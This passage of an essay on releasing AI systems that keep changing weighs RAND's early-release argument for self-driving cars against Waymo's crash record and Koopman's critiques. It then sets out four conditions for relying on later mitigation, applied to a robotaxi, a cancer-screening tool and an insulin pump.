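Ullrich and colleagues take a strict view of the first two rows. Fine-tuning a network changes its weights and so redefines its behaviour, which they say makes all earlier validation obsolete. They conclude that developers cannot save work by validating a general-purpose network once and then adapting it to each task. The old test cases are still useful for comparing the network before and after fine-tuning.

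If updates arrive every few weeks, people cannot redo this work by hand each time. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* describes a specification from the European standards body ETSI for automating part of it. The company turns each requirement into a measurement with a threshold. A model update, data drift or an anomaly triggers a new round of measurements, and software reports which requirements the system still meets. Outside auditors can access the results directly.

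Automation works for the first three rows of the table, which engineers can express as numbers. It would not have helped with the last row. The system could have passed every automated check before the fog problem was discovered, because nobody had written a check for fog.

The last row also needs more than a new test. Adding fog to the list of known conditions fixes the omission but not the reasoning that caused it. Perhaps the engineers had assumed that a condition was safe if the test cars had met it without trouble, and the test cars had met only light fog. The engineers would then have to find every other condition they had accepted on the same grounds, such as spray or low sun, and retest them before relying on the argument for the new version.

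## Deciding whether later mitigation can justify release

Manufacturers release AI systems knowing that some insufficiencies are still undiscovered. They can argue that this is acceptable because engineers can deal with many problems later through monitors, restrictions and updates. Whether this argument justifies release depends on what would be lost by delaying it and on who bears the risk in the meantime.

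### The cost of waiting

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made the best-known case for early release in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND report. They compared a policy that permits the sale of self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that delay sales until the cars are 75% or 90% safer.

Self-driving cars save about N × s × b lives a year, where N is the number of people who would otherwise die on the roads each year, s is the share of all miles that self-driving cars cover, and b is the fraction by which their death rate is lower. With N at 37,000, roughly the American total for 2016, cars that are 10% safer and cover 1% of miles save 37 lives a year. Cars that are 90% safer and cover 80% of miles save about 26,600. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) documents the full model, which also allows for changes in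 how much people drive, improvements in ordinary cars, and how far self-driving cars can be upgraded.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives two of the 500 futures that Kalra and Groves examined:

| | Release when 10% safer | Release when nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Sales begin | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars are about 90% safer than human drivers | By 2035 | From the start |
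| Cars cover 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In none of the 500 futures did waiting save more lives in the long run.

Most of the difference comes from starting 20 years sooner, because new cars take decades to replace old ones. The result is therefore a strong argument against a 20-year delay but a weaker one against spending six months on an independent distance sensor. Spread evenly, the 520,000 lives come to 26,000 for each year of delay, but that figure assumes that every self-driving car in the country is delayed. If one manufacturer took an extra six months, the number of lives lost would be a small fraction of that.

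Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, point out that the RAND analysis assumes everyone knows at release how safe the cars are. Suppose instead that a car is equally likely to have 30% fewer crashes than human drivers or 10% more. On average it is 10% safer, so it meets the lower RAND threshold. If the operator would quickly recognise and withdraw the worse car, the expected benefit rises to nearly 15%. If nobody would notice, there is an even chance that a car more dangerous than human drivers stays on the road.

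Kalra also warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than any other outcome. She thought the right threshold was probably "somewhere in between" slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND discloses that her spouse was president of Nuro, a start-up developing self-driving vehicles, and says he had no influence on the work.

### Waymo's crash record

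Waymo cites the RAND research as a reason not to wait for perfection, and it has crash data that Kalra and Groves lacked. Over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 82% lower, which amounts to 841 fewer crashes. The figures also imply about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, compared with 58 for human drivers over the same distance.

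Waymo counts the crashes it must report to NHTSA, whoever was at fault. It calculates the human crash rate from police-reported crashes and mileage in the same counties, weighted towards the areas where its cars drive most. It then adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

Independent researchers reached a similar result with older data. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit, compared driverless and human crash rates. *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* (Lewinsky) reports that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, but that Austin was an exception. Waymo's later figures show 84% fewer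 injury crashes in Austin, but they cover a different period and measure something slightly different.

These results weaken the assumption Kalra and Groves made at RAND that rapid improvement in cars was implausible without widespread deployment. Waymo passed the 75% mark for injury crashes within 50 million miles, and Americans drive about 64,000 times that distance in a year. A small fleet in a few cities may therefore provide much of the learning while exposing far fewer people to risk.

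Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, objects to comparing a new robotaxi full of safety equipment with a human average that includes drunk drivers and 20-year-old cars. The age of the cars seems to explain little of the safety gap. Waymo cites an insurance study in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Drunk and distracted drivers are harder to exclude, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

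The campaign group Families for Safe Streets wants a higher standard. According to Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer*, it proposed in June 2026 that automated vehicles be at least ten times safer than human drivers before full-scale deployment. Waymo's figures imply that its vehicles are about 19 times safer when measured by serious-injury crashes, but only 5.6 times safer when measured by all injury crashes.

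The record's omissions matter more for a release decision. It covers only surface streets, so it provides no evidence about freeways, where Waymo's cars kept driving into closed lanes. It pools many software releases, and a new one could be much worse than the average. Waymo has also driven too few miles for a reliable comparison of deaths. A car that illegally passes a school bus or delays an ambulance does not affect the figures unless there is a crash.

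Before release, Waymo uses twelve criteria to judge whether its cars are safe enough. It does not treat the record as proof that they are. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to decide when a car is ready.

### People who never agreed to the risk

A pedestrian crossing in front of a robotaxi has not agreed to help develop it. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that releasing immature cars can transfer risk from future road users, who will benefit from the lessons, to present ones. *AI vs. Human Drivers*, on Schneier on Security, includes a comparison with defending a cancer drug trial by saying that people would die of cancer anyway during the trial.

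Pedestrians have not agreed to the risk from human drivers either. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of GHSA, the association of American state highway safety offices, complains that people expect automated cars to be flawless but quietly accept deaths caused by human drivers. Scanlon, whose research supplies Waymo's human benchmarks, argues that failing to introduce a safety technology causes harm that keeps accumulating.

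The lack of consent seems a weak reason to keep a car off the road if the car lowers everyone's risk, but a much stronger one if it raises some people's risk. Koopman imagines a country where self-driving cars cut annual road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. He does not expect this to happen, but the example shows that most people care about more than the total number of deaths.

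Waymo's data are reassuring about broad groups. Its cars had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 86% fewer involving cyclists. But a small group could still be at greater risk. Human drivers would have had about 93 pedestrian injury crashes, and Waymo's cars had seven. If road workers would have been the victims in one of the 93 but were the victims in all seven of Waymo's, their injury crashes would have increased sevenfold, and the overall reduction for pedestrians would still be 93%.

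### A good average and a specific danger

Koopman and Widen explain that NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, usually orders or negotiates recalls over specific features or behaviours, so a car with an excellent crash rate can still have a defect that is unreasonable under the law. Similarly, a driver with a perfect 40-year record is still liable in court for running a red light and hitting someone.

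Koopman therefore proposes several minimum requirements in place of a single average. A car should be at least as safe overall as comparable human-driven cars. It should also obey road rules, avoid crashes that are reasonably preventable, and not put any identifiable group at substantially greater risk. Better performance on one requirement cannot make up for failing another. He accepts that cars need not be perfect and that there is no reason to withhold them once they meet every requirement.

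Taken literally, this could keep a very beneficial fleet off the road because of one minor failing. At Waymo's rates, the hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars would prevent about 226 injury crashes a year. Grounding it because the cars sometimes mishandle school buses would probably do more harm than good.

But the operator has other options, such as keeping the cars away from school routes when buses are running. If that removed 2% of their miles and human drivers took over those trips, the fleet would prevent four or five fewer injury crashes a year. That may well be justified to protect children. Better safety on average is a reason to keep the fleet running, but it does not justify leaving in place a danger that the operator could remove with so little loss of that benefit.

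### Less reason to test beforehand

Companies can also test less when they expect to update a system later. Suppose an extra month of testing costs $5 million and would reveal a defect. If the company skips it, the repair costs $3 million after release and the defect does $4 million of harm to other people. Testing is cheaper overall, but skipping it saves the company $2 million unless it has to pay for the harm.

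Lawsuits, recalls and suspended permits can penalize a company for releasing a defective AI system. These penalties work only if someone traces the harm to the defect, so companies have the least incentive to test for the defects that are hardest to trace.

Koopman and Wagner warn developers not to set low safety goals on the argument that updates will fix the bugs. But they accept that testing cannot settle every safety question, since rare events can be missing even from 100 million miles of recorded driving.

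One proposal would let a developer release a car with less certainty about its safety than traditional safety engineering demands, provided the developer monitors it more strictly afterwards. The developer must still have good reason to expect the car to be safe, based on sound engineering and as much testing as is practicable. The developer must also investigate near misses instead of waiting for deaths.

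### Four conditions for relying on later mitigation

Whether later mitigation can justify release depends on the product as well as the developer. Harm continues until people notice the pattern and the operator restricts use. The restriction then has to stay until the product is repaired, which may never happen if the hardware cannot support a repair.

Later mitigation can therefore support a release only if all of these conditions hold:

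| Condition | A way to check it before release |
|---|---|
| The first failures are tolerable | Estimate how many failures there will be, whom they could hurt and how badly |
| Someone will notice the failure | Plant known errors in recordings and count how many the monitoring team finds |
| The operator can restrict use quickly | Hold an unannounced drill and time how long the limit takes to reach every product |
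| A repair can run on the installed hardware | Run a larger network on the production computer, and check that the sensors capture enough information in difficult conditions |

If a condition fails, the developer needs to change the design, limit the release or gather much stronger evidence beforehand.

"First failures" can add up. If the hypothetical fleet's risk is heavy-tailed, nearly all of its roughly 73 hazardous encounters a year will have new causes. Together, these encounters have to be tolerable. A reasonable minimum, following Koopman, is that they leave no group of people at substantially greater risk than before.

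The operator also has to be willing to restrict the system. Waymo could take its cars off freeways within a day, but it didn't when they began entering closed lanes again in October 2026. It would help to decide before release which events trigger a restriction and who can impose it.

### A robotaxi

A robotaxi company can often learn of a crash within minutes, restrict its cars the same day and fix most problems with software. Outsiders are less able to notice a pattern. CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026) reports that IIHS considers the federal monitoring system inadequate for a large-scale expansion. Regulators should therefore require direct access to the company's data before such an expansion.

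Relying on later mitigation requires that the first failures be tolerable, and this is the condition least likely to be met, especially on freeways. A car at 65 miles an hour has more than ten times the kinetic energy it has at 20. If it drives into a closed lane, it could kill several road workers before anyone knows that the software has a problem. Restricting the software quickly after that would protect only later crews.

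The company should therefore test its driverless cars on freeways with trained drivers, at a few hundred different closures, before releasing them there. On city streets, it could start sooner with a few cars at low speeds and an independent distance sensor that can trigger the brakes.

### A diagnostic tool whose errors surface years later

Suppose an AI tool reads 100,000 cancer screening scans a year, of which 600 show cancer, and hospitals rely on it to clear scans without a radiologist. A new type of scanner then makes it miss 30 more cancers a year. If missed cancers take two years to be discovered, about 60 more patients will have had a false all-clear before anyone has much reason to investigate.

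The hospitals could switch the tool off in an afternoon, and the developer could probably retrain it, but no one would notice the error in time.

Checking a small random sample would not solve this. If radiologists re-read 5% of the cleared scans, they would find only one or two of the 30 extra missed cancers a year, too few to reveal a pattern. Before release, the hospitals should arrange for a radiologist to read every scan independently until enough patients' outcomes are known, and again for a period after each change of scanner, although this gives up much of the saving in labour.

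Alternatively, they could use the tool only to point out possible cancers that a radiologist has missed, never to clear a scan. Its misses would then leave patients no worse off than before, as long as radiologists were not less careful because they expected the tool to catch their mistakes.

### A device that cannot be updated remotely

Consider an insulin pump that uses AI to set doses and has no wireless connection. If the manufacturer discovers that the pump sometimes gives too much insulin, it has to ask users to bring their pumps in. If 5% of the remaining pumps come in each week, the average pump stays in use for another 20 weeks.

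If the defect causes one dangerous dose a week across all the pumps and the manufacturer notices after four weeks, the pumps will deliver about 24 dangerous doses in total without a remote limit. With a remote limit that took two days to reach every pump, they would deliver about four. Without the limit, the pump therefore fails the condition of quick restriction. It may also be impossible to repair the defect without replacing the pump. The first version would then have to be safe enough to stay unchanged for its whole life, which Koopman and Wagner say is what traditional safety engineering assumes.

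Before release, the manufacturer should add a dose limit that the AI cannot override and a switch that returns the pump to a fixed schedule set by a doctor. It should also keep a phone number for every user. If calls persuaded 90% of users to flip the switch within two days, the number of dangerous doses would fall from 24 to about six. Selling only a few hundred pumps in the first year would reduce the number further, although rare problems would then take longer to appear. If even one overdose could kill and the dose limit could not prevent it, these measures would not be enough, and the manufacturer should leave dosing decisions to a simpler controller.
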